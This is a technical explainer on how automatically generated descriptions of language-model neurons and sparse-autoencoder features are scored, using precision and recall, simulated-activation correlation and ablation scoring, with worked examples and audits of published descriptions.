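# How to evaluate automatically generated descriptions of neural network features

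## What a feature description claims, and what can be checked

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many thousands of internal numbers at each one. Researchers take one of those numbers, collect passages where it is high, and ask a second model for a short phrase describing what the passages have in common. That phrase is a feature description. Researchers rely on these descriptions when they browse a model's internals or decide which internal numbers to turn up or down. A wrong description can mislead them badly, so most projects also score each description.

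*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set the pattern for later work. GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron in the older model GPT-2, and it also scored the descriptions. OpenAI gave the number of neurons as 307,200 in its announcement of the same title.

Feature descriptions are hard to score because nobody has a ground-truth description to compare them with. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists two machine-written descriptions for one feature of GPT-2. One explainer wrote "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts", and another wrote "phrases related to stopping or cessation". The sentence "they quit smoking" fits the second description but not the first, so at most one of the two is exactly right. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automated description pipelines,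 notes that every score is therefore a stand-in for ground truth, and that different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same description.

### Neurons, SAE features and activations

A neuron is one of a model's own units. Its activation is the value it takes on a given token, and it fires when that value exceeds zero or a threshold the researcher sets. The model that contains the neuron is called the subject model, to distinguish it from the models that write and test descriptions.

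Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, describes it as networks using almost perpendicular directions in their activation space to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, a concept need not line up with any one neuron.

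A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull those concepts apart. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the subject model's activations as a few active units out of many thousands. In the basic form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the vector x of activations at a token passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

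z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors, all adjusted during training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the original x, and the second, a penalty with weight λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Gao and colleagues' own design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is one SAE feature. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yields more than 4,000 features, and *DECODE* gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features per SAE.

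Neurons and SAE features can be scored in the same way because each gives one number per token, so "feature" can refer to either. But a neuron is part of the subject model, whereas an SAE feature is a learned approximation that can have defects of its own, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. When a description doesn't match an SAE feature, the problem may therefore be in the feature rather than the description.

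### From corpus to score

The pipeline starts with a corpus. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their subject models and SAEs over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded when each feature fired. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features in an average layer never fired, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5 per cent never fired. A feature that looks dead may therefore fire on longer passages or a different corpus, but the pipeline can't describe it until it does.

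A language model called the explainer then writes the description. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens between double angle brackets and their activations listed after each passage, and asked for a concise description of the pattern. They estimate the cost at $200 per million features. Top-activating passages, those on which the feature fires most strongly, led to concise and specific descriptions that missed the feature's weaker firings. When the passages were drawn evenly from across the range of activations, the descriptions were sometimes too broad to mean much.

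The explainer's evidence is also incomplete because the feature fires on all 40 passages it is given. Tian and colleagues observe that such examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do. If "stop" follows "don't" in all 40 passages, this suggests that the context matters, but the explainer is never given a passage where "stop" appears and the feature doesn't fire.

In the last step, a scorer, usually another language model or a second call to the same one, applies the description to passages, and a program compares the results with the feature's real activations. These passages should be different from the ones given to the explainer. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) insist on this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, because a description can otherwise score well by capturing accidental patterns in the examples it was based on.

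In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use feature descriptions in a detector of machine-written text, so that an auditor can read the reasons for its verdicts. For each SAE feature, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads 10 documents from across the range of activations, including some that don't activate the feature, and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then sorts 50 documents into activation bands using only the description, and the description's score is the rank correlation between this sorting and the true one. The stricter version of the detector uses only features that score above 0.7. An auditor who reads "flagged because of feature X, which responds to Y" is therefore relying on this correlation, and needs to know how far a high score supports the claim that the feature responds to Y.

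### Four claims in one phrase

A reader can find at least four claims in the description "the word 'stop'", and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

| Claim | What it amounts to | Score that tests it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Precision claim | Text that fits the description makes the feature fire | Synthetic test data: a model writes text to fit the description and the subject model processes it |
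| Recall claim | Text that makes the feature fire fits the description | Judgments by a language model on real passages |
| Strength claim | The description predicts how strongly the feature fires | Simulated activations: a model guesses the activation on each token |
| Output claim | Changing the feature changes the subject model's output accordingly | Steering: researchers alter the activation and examine the output |

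The strict reading combines the precision and recall claims. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) formalize it as the claim that, for every input q in a test set, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set of strings that the description E picks out. Either half can fail on its own. With their example description, "years between 2000 and 2003", a neuron that doesn't activate on "2001" violates the precision claim (which they call a Type I error), and a neuron that activates on "pizza" violates the recall claim (Type II). No formula can settle whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. A person or model has to decide which strings fit the description, and every score depends on those decisions.

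The pairings in the table are approximate. A judge model can also test the precision claim if some of its passages fit the description but do not activate the feature. Random samples seldom include such passages, which is why EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. Simulated activations likewise test the strength claim together with the precision and recall claims, and how much each claim affects the result depends on the passages.

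Paulo and colleagues think the strength claim adds little for SAE features. Such a feature is at zero on nearly every token, so a predictor could capture most of the variation by guessing only whether the feature fires, and assigning the average firing value whenever it guesses yes. That seems right for very sparse features. The argument is weaker for a neuron that is active across much of the corpus, where most of the variation may be between weak and strong firing.

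The output claim is the only one that reading passages cannot establish. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description "fires on full stops" is true whether the neuron prepares a capital letter for the next word or adds one to a count of sentences. A feature can also have a clear effect on the output but no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. EleutherAI found another that fires on a jumble of function words and punctuation, which the explainer could not interpret until it was shown that the feature raises the probability of "she" and "her". Huang and colleagues describe the distinction as one between information that a model encodes and information that it uses.

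### Precision and recall on the "stop" feature

Treat the description as a predictor: it picks out certain passages, and for each of these it predicts that the feature fires. Then

precision = (passages that fit and on which the feature fires) / (passages that fit)

recall = (passages that fit and on which the feature fires) / (passages on which the feature fires)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

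F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a description with very poor precision has a low F1 even if its recall is perfect.

A small example, based on a real neuron, shows how the measures behave. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad. EleutherAI's version is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs in 100 passages of a 10,000-passage corpus (all numbers are invented). The feature fires equally strongly on 20 of them: 12 where "stop" follows "don't" and 8 where it follows "won't".

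| Description (invented numbers) | Passages that fit | Of these, feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The feature doesn't fire on four in five of the passages that fit the broad description, but checking only passages where it fires would not reveal this error. It fires on every passage that fits the narrow description, but also on "won't stop", which that description never covers. Because the feature always fires with the same strength, checking the claim about strength only requires checking whether it fires.

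Plain accuracy, the share of all passages on which prediction and feature agree, would be useless here because the broad description is right on 9,920 of the 10,000 passages, or 99.2 per cent, but a description that fits no text at all is right on 9,980.

Precision also depends on the corpus. Adding 100 passages from a driving manual, all with "stop" and none with "don't stop" or "won't stop", halves the broad description's precision to 0.10 but leaves its recall at 1.00. Precision depends on the threshold for firing too. Oikarinen and colleagues count a feature as active only on a top fraction of inputs, such as the top 5 per cent. Raising such a threshold can only lower precision or leave it unchanged, because fewer of the passages that fit the description count as firing, while recall may rise or fall. Precision figures from different corpora or thresholds are therefore hardly comparable.

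Some features cannot be described well. The description "Korean text" would have poor recall for Anthropic's polysemantic neuron, which also fires on citations, dialogue and HTTP requests. Naming all four themes might fix this, but it would turn the description into a list. Low precision can also result from the feature itself. Among 1,347 SAE features with high interpretability scores, Tian and colleagues found 82 that fired on at most half of the new texts a model had written to resemble their activating examples. Human annotators mostly could not tell the texts that failed to activate a feature from those that did. It is hard to see how rewording the description of such a feature would make it more precise.

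Some authors reverse the comparison by taking the concept as the truth and measuring how well the feature detects it. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. Under that convention, the description "the word 'stop'" has precision 1.00 and recall 0.20. Its F1 stays at 0.33 because F1 treats the two kinds of error alike. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring descriptions, uses the reversed convention. Its "purity" score averages precision over many thresholds and drops when a feature fires strongly on text without the concept, which is a failure of recall as defined above.

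"Sensitivity" is more confusing because researchers have used it for both precision and recall. Tian and colleagues use it for the share of matching texts on which the feature fires, which is precision here. Paulo and colleagues apply it to descriptions, where it means recall. Readers can tell which is meant from the denominator. Dividing by the number of passages that fit the description gives precision in the sense used here, and dividing by the number on which the feature fires gives recall.

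## Scoring by simulated activations

Precision, recall and F1 account only for whether a feature fires, but the scoring method that OpenAI published in 2023 also accounts for how strongly it fires. A language model called the simulator receives the description and some test passages, without the real activations, and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers still compare explainers this way. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that its method for describing polysemantic neurons achieves higher activation correlations than earlier single-pass methods.

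### From a description to predicted numbers

The prompt for OpenAI's simulator, GPT-4, begins with an instruction to predict a neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, on each token of a short document, and a reminder that most activations will be 0. Worked examples follow, each pairing a description of another neuron with that neuron's activations on a few passages. OpenAI rescaled the positive activations in these examples to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so that neurons with very different raw values are shown on the same scale. The prompt ends with the description being tested and a new passage.

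A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the numbers "0" to "10" are among those tokens. The predicted activation is the average of the eleven numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

s = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k), with both sums over k = 0, 1, …, 10

Suppose the simulator gives "0" a probability of 0.1, "7" 0.2, "8" 0.5 and "9" 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 on tokens that are not numbers. Then s = (0 + 1.4 + 4.0 + 0.9) / 0.9 = 7.0. This expected value reflects some of the uncertainty in the simulator's prediction, which would be lost if the researcher took the most likely number, 8. It can also be a number to which the simulator assigns a low probability, as when an even split between 0 and 8 gives 4.

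OpenAI collected the probabilities in two ways. In the token-by-token mode, each call contains the passage up to one token, and the simulator's next token is the activation for that token. A 64-token passage takes 64 calls.

In the all-at-once mode, the prompt lists the whole passage, one token per line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position of its input, so a single pass gives the probabilities of "0", "1" and the other activation values at each "unknown". This yields all 64 predictions without the simulator generating any text. The researcher needs an interface that returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) for tokens inside the prompt. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that this requirement rules out most proprietary models as simulators.

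In this mode, the most likely next entry after a run of "unknown"s is another "unknown". OpenAI's worked examples switch from "unknown" to numbers partway through, presumably so that the numbers keep enough probability to measure. Dividing by Σ p(k) then discards the probability assigned to everything else.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can ask the simulator to write out its predicted activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect scores, prompts Gemini Flash for a list of numbers between 0 and 10. The paper describes these predictions as token-level but prompts for only one number per text. These numbers can show which texts activate the feature more, but not which tokens in them do.

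### Calculating the correlation

Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over all the test tokens. The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

An early scorer from Neuronpedia includes a small test case. It pairs the description "fast animals" with two snippets, "the quick brown fox" and "spotted leopard sprints at", and gives an activation for each token. The predictions below are invented.

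| Token | Real activation a | Prediction s | a − 1.125 | s − 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −1.125 | −3 | 3.375 |
| quick | 2 | 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| brown | 0 | 0 | −1.125 | −3 | 3.375 |
| fox | 2.5 | 8 | 1.375 | 5 | 6.875 |
| spotted | 0.5 | 1 | −0.625 | −2 | 1.25 |
| leopard | 2.5 | 10 | 1.375 | 7 | 9.625 |
| sprints | 1.5 | 2 | 0.375 | −1 | −0.375 |
| at | 0 | 0 | −1.125 | −3 | 3.375 |

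The products add up to 27.5. The squared deviations add up to 106 for the predictions and 8.875 for the real activations, so r = 27.5 / √(106 × 8.875) = 0.90. Neuronpedia's own run of the test case, with a real simulator, scored 0.89.

Doubling every prediction leaves r at 0.90. The average rises from 3 to 6 and every deviation doubles, so the numerator doubles to 55. The squared deviations of the predictions now add up to 424, four times as much, so the square root of their sum also doubles and the two changes cancel. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change r either.

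This is convenient because the simulator's scale has no fixed relation to the feature's raw values. Without rescaling, the predictions in the table have a total squared error of 88, much worse than the 8.875 from a constant guess of 1.125. After the best linear rescaling, they account for r², or 80 per cent, of the variance in the real activations. However, a simulator can also misjudge the overall level of activation without losing any score.

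The correlation is undefined when the predictions are all equal, for instance when the simulator predicts 0 throughout, or when the real activations are all equal, because the denominator is then zero. OpenAI calculated one correlation over the tokens of all the test passages, which makes this rarer than calculating a separate one for each passage would.

### The choice of test passages

According to Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), OpenAI's explainer wrote each description from a neuron's five top-activating passages, and the simulator then predicted the neuron's activations on five to ten new ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two versions of the test. Random-only scoring uses five random 64-token passages, and top-and-random scoring adds five top-activating ones.

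Random passages show how well the description predicts the feature on ordinary text, but the feature may barely fire in five of them. If an SAE feature fires on one token in 1,000, and its firings are assumed for simplicity to be independent, the chance that it never fires in 320 tokens is 0.999³²⁰, or about 73 per cent. The score is then undefined. Top-activating passages guarantee some firing, but they make the test easier, because it then mostly measures whether the description fits the neuron's strongest firings. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) consider this still worth testing for a polysemantic neuron.

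The random-only and top-and-random versions can give very different scores for the same description, because large activations dominate the sums in the formula. Suppose a feature fires with strength 10 on one token in each of the five top passages, and the simulator predicts exactly that. In the five random passages, the feature fires with strength 1 on eight tokens for reasons the description misses, while the simulator predicts 1 on two other tokens. The random-only score is −0.01 and the top-and-random score is 0.99. Real average scores were also higher with the top-and-random version. Atkinson and Feucht describe OpenAI's scores as generally quite low, and the top-and-random ones as more encouraging.

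Later projects have used other mixtures, and averages from different mixtures aren't comparable. Neuronpedia's early scorer used 20 top-activating passages and no random ones. Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating passages and added 5 random ones to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues address this dilemma for studies with human raters in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They use importance sampling, which generally means drawing informative inputs more often and giving each of them less weight to compensate, so that the result still estimates the correlation over all inputs. Together with a correction for raters' errors, this cuts the cost by a factor of about 60.

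### Results on GPT-2 XL

Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 across the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. A description with that score accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activations on the test passages.

OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent. OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. This is a narrower claim than saying the description is correct, and Huang and colleagues found a precision of only 0.64 on a sample of these neurons. OpenAI also considered most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

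OpenAI's scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower for larger subject models. Stronger explainers raised scores slightly, although GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

Oikarinen and Weng point out that a low score can have three causes: the neuron has no simple description, the explainer wrote a bad one, or the simulator applied it badly. One of OpenAI's experiments helps to separate them. It started from a random direction in the activation space of layer 10, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. GPT-4 described the direction and simulated its activations. OpenAI then held those predictions fixed, adjusted the weights to raise the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and repeated the cycle.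 The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, whereas the neurons in that layer averaged 0.147. The explainer and simulator were the same in both cases, so much of the difference must come from the neurons. But OpenAI had optimised these directions for the score, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would describe directions chosen for another reason.

### OpenAI's checks on the score

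Correlation was a cheap substitute for a test that OpenAI regarded as better, ablation scoring. In that test, the researcher runs the subject model with the simulated activations in place of the neuron's real ones and measures how much the output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the subject model's next-token probabilities at every position of text x. The numerator compares them with the probabilities when the simulated values s(x) replace neuron n's activations, and the denominator does the same with n fixed at its mean activation μ. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. AvgJSD averages it over token positions, and E averages over texts. A score of 1 means the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and a score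 of 0 means they preserve it no better than the mean does. Because the size of the activations now matters, OpenAI first had to rescale the simulated activations to the neuron's own units.

OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. Oikarinen and Weng found the same in image models, where the relationship was clearly quadratic. If the ablation score rises with the square of the correlation, a description with a correlation of 0.4 has a quarter of the ablation score of one with 0.8. They also note that most of OpenAI's descriptions had ablation scores very close to 0 on random passages. The test shows whether the predicted activations can replace the neuron's real ones. A description can score well without mentioning any effect on the output, so a high ablation score is not evidence for a claim about how the neuron affects the output.

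The other check addressed the worry that a description could read as nonsense to a person and still let a second copy of GPT-4 recover the activations. OpenAI had contractors compare descriptions, and the contractors preferred the ones that scored well. This makes nonsense descriptions unlikely as a general explanation of high scores. Oikarinen and Weng would rather remove the risk by using different models as explainer and simulator, since two copies of one model can also share a misunderstanding.

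### A simulator trained for the task

Prompting a large general-purpose model is slow, and the worked examples and "unknown" markers make every prompt long. Choi and colleagues at Transluce fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only to simulate activations. Given a description followed by a passage, it outputs a predicted activation from 0 to 10 at each token of the passage instead of predicting the next token.

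Such a simulator would ideally be trained on accurate descriptions paired with real activations, but writing accurate descriptions by hand takes a lot of work. Choi and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. An explainer wrote several candidate descriptions for each of about 2,100 neurons, and they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, both good and bad. They then used this simulator to rank the candidates for 2,000 new neurons and trained a second simulator on the top-ranked ones.

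The second simulator in turn helped to train an explainer. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates per neuron for 2,000 neurons, and Choi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The improved explainer then wrote 25 candidates for every one of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, and the best went into a public database. Scores can differ widely between candidates for the same neuron. For a neuron whose top passages contain strings such as "obtain", "stabilito" and "CLOSED NOTABUG", the description "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

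On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on held-out passages and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert could revise each description after seeing its score but wrote only about three per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. Because Choi and colleagues had trained the explainer on descriptions that their simulator scored highly, they repeated the comparison with an ordinary prompted simulator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The same descriptions lost more than a third of their score with a different simulator, so a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the description. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would make.

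Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the score, because some win by luck. Here the effect was small, and scores on the passages used for choosing differed from those on fresh passages by only 0.04 on average. The inflation can be serious when researchers choose the neurons themselves by score. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compares several explainer prompts. With GPT-4 as explainer, OpenAI's original prompt scored best on a set of "interpretable" neurons, but that set consisted of neurons on which GPT-4 had already scored well with the same prompt. The advantage disappeared on randomly chosen neurons.

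### Simulation for image models

Oikarinen and Weng carried the method over to neurons in image classifiers. Their simulator is SigLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors and measures how well a phrase fits an image. For a concept c and an image x, the estimated probability that the image contains the concept is

P(c | x) = σ(a · E_T(c)E_I(x) + a · b)

where E_T(c) and E_I(x) are the vectors for phrase and image, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The constants a and b come from calibration against labelled images, so that the probabilities match human labels. A description with several concepts gets a weighted sum, s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x), and an ordinary one-phrase description is the case with a single concept of weight 1.

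The image vectors don't depend on the description, so SigLIP has to compute them only once. This made it practical to score every description on 10,000 test images, without selecting ones that activated the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng wanted to cover the whole range of activations because the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of its effect on accuracy and loss in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, and a description based on the top images missed the dogs.

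In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, descriptions from three earlier methods had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.19, while Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists of concepts reached 0.38. A different SigLIP model had helped to write those lists, which may have favoured them, but they still scored highest with a simulator from another model family. The lists' average ablation score was only 0.07.

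### What graded predictions add

Predicting an activation for every token lets a researcher see where a description goes wrong as well as how often. If the simulator predicts a strong activation on "fox" but the feature fires on "quick", the mistake is visible, whereas a yes-or-no prediction for the whole passage would count as correct. Ablation scoring also requires token-level predictions, because it puts the predicted activations into the subject model.

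How much the strengths add to the score itself depends on the feature. On the eight tokens in the table, a predictor that knew exactly where the feature fires, but nothing about how strongly, would score 0.83. In general such a predictor scores

r = 1 / √(1 + v² / (1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and v is the standard deviation of its firing strengths divided by their mean. Paulo and colleagues' case for ignoring strength rests on p being small in SAE features. A small p does help, but the spread of the strengths matters as well. For a very sparse feature with v = 0.3, knowing only where it fires is enough for a score of 0.96. With v = 1 the same knowledge gives 0.71, and half of the variance remains unexplained.

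## Why a high simulation score can mislead

Most simulation scores for language models are computed from only 10 to 25 passages per feature, and usually at least half of those passages are among the ones that activate the feature most strongly. Huang and colleagues show with a short calculation that an inaccurate description can easily get a perfect score on such a small test.

### How ten passages can miss an error

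Their example is a neuron that fires on "2000" but not on "2001", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. In OpenAI's top-and-random test, the five top-activating passages all contain "2000", so the description is right about each of them, and only a random passage that contains "2001" can reveal the error. If a share n of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

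1 − (1 − n)⁵

which is about 5n when n is small. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the test misses the error 99.5 per cent of the time.

The same calculation applies to the "stop" feature. In the invented corpus of 10,000 passages, the feature fires on 12 passages with "don't stop" and 8 with "won't stop", and "stop" occurs in 80 others. The broad description, "the word 'stop'", wrongly predicts that the feature fires on those 80. So n = 0.008, and the probability that the test exposes the error is 1 − 0.992⁵, or 3.9 per cent.

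The narrow description, "'stop' after 'don't'", is wrong about the 8 passages with "won't stop". The five top-activating passages come from the 20 on which the feature fires, and because it fires equally strongly on all of them, any five are equally likely. The chance that all five contain "don't stop" is

(12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18) × (9/17) × (8/16) = 0.051

so the narrow description fails on at least one top-activating passage about 95 per cent of the time.

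The next table compares the resulting scores. It assumes 64-token passages with at most one "stop" each, and a perfect simulator that predicts the same value on every "stop" that fits the description and 0 on every other token.

| Description (invented numbers) | Correlation over the whole corpus | Most common score on five top and five random passages |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 0.45 | 1.00 |
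| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The small test ranks the broad description above the narrow one, although the narrow one has a higher correlation over the corpus and a higher F1. It also can't distinguish the broad description from the exact one. Even when a random passage shows that the broad description is too broad, its score only falls to 0.91, because the five top-activating passages still raise its score. The narrow description scores higher than the broad one in roughly one test in 500.

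This happens because the feature fires on 0.2 per cent of the corpus but on at least half of the test passages. On average, a test contains five passages where the broad description correctly predicts firing and 0.04 where it wrongly does. Its precision is therefore about 0.99 in the test, against 0.20 in the corpus. EleutherAI calls simulation scoring "biased toward recall" for this reason. Paulo and colleagues explain that researchers accept the bias because using top-activating passages reduces the variance of the score with little compute. They say SAE features activate in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so the distortion is much larger for those features than in the "stop" example.

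Five random passages are usually enough to catch a very broad description. If a description wrongly predicts firing on half of the corpus, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five will be a counterexample. If it is wrong on a tenth of the corpus, the chance is 41 per cent. Smaller errors, such as leaving out a condition on the context, are more likely to be missed. A researcher would need 373 random passages for a 95 per cent chance of finding a counterexample to the description "the word 'stop'".

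Top-activating passages test recall only for the strongest firings, which limits the bias toward recall. If the "stop" feature fired slightly more strongly after "don't" than after "won't", all five top-activating passages would contain "don't stop", and the narrow description would also score 1.00.

Explainers are especially likely to write broad descriptions for polysemantic neurons. According to *NeuronScope*, methods that allow only one description for such a neuron produce vague generalisations. A test with few counterexamples will seldom penalise such descriptions.

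### An audit of 300 high-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues also tested descriptions that OpenAI had published. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each neuron.

The first set tested precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. Huang and colleagues then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL, the subject model, and counted the neuron as firing if its activation was above zero on any token of the word or phrase. For the second set, which tested recall, they searched a large corpus for words and phrases on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the description.

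Huang and colleagues then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and removed incorrect and ambiguous ones from the test sets. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on descriptions of spelling, because it has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so the researchers used a small program for those descriptions.

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the same descriptions with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the descriptions carry information about their neurons. But on average a neuron failed to fire on more than a third of the examples that fit its description, and half of the examples it fired on did not fit.

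The description "days of the week" was both too broad and too narrow for its neuron. The neuron fired on weekdays after "on", but also on "Google" or "Facebook" after "on". The weekdays it didn't fire on had no "on" before them. As with the "stop" feature, the description gave the right words but left out the context. Another neuron, described as firing on "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words for big or major changes. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions with recall errors and found at least six in which the neuron fired on opposites. In most of the others, the neuron fired on a coherent but unrelated concept, as a polysemantic neuron would.

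Descriptions of a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. One likely reason is that a description like "words that begin with 'an'" leaves less room for interpretation than one like "technology-related words".

The recall figure may understate how good the descriptions are, because it counts even the weakest firings, whereas OpenAI's claim for high-scoring descriptions covered only the strongest. The same low threshold raises the precision figure. Neither figure estimates what a user would find in ordinary text, because GPT-3.5 chose the examples for the precision test without regard to how common they are. In the "2000 and 2001" example, about half of the test sentences would contain "2001" even if the corpus hardly ever mentioned it.

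Huang and colleagues also used a trained linear classifier to combine the activations of neurons with similar descriptions. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 of these neurons, but 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69 using the same method, so most of the improvement came from the classifier. Their tests of whether the neurons affect the model's output were even more discouraging.

Across the 300 descriptions, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1. This sounds as if the score were useless, but all 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If ρ is the correlation across all neurons, and the standard deviation of scores in the selected group is u times the overall one, the standard formula for the correlation within the group is

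ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ = 0.6 and u = 0.2, this gives only 0.15. The observed figure is even lower, although with 300 descriptions chance could move it by about 0.1 in either direction. The audit is good evidence against preferring a description that scores 0.95 to one that scores 0.82. It doesn't show whether either is better than a description that scores 0.2, because the sample included no scores that low. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of two tests in which a judge classifies passages. This suggests that the score separates good descriptions from bad ones over a wider range, but those tests also lack deliberately difficult counterexamples and probably miss some of the same errors.

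### High scorers in Llama 3.1

Puri and colleagues used FADE to score the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had published for 1,000 random neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then compared the whole sample with the 10 per cent that had the highest simulation scores.

The top tenth by simulation score did only slightly better than the sample as a whole on two of FADE's measures, clarity and responsiveness, and did worse on a third, purity. Clarity compares a neuron's activations on texts written to fit the description with its activations on random texts. Responsiveness makes a similar comparison between corpus texts that a judge rates as expressing the concept and texts rated as not expressing it. Purity falls when a neuron fires strongly on text without the concept. If simulation scores were a good guide to quality, the top tenth should have done clearly better on FADE's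 measures.

One neuron, for example, has a published description about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", with a simulation score of 0.77. The neuron does fire on such names, and the description did well on clarity and responsiveness. But the neuron also fires on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code, so the description's purity was close to zero. Puri and colleagues' pipeline described the neuron as responding to "is", which lowered clarity and responsiveness but raised purity considerably. They consider this description more accurate, but it leaves out the names and the code, which a good description would also have to mention.

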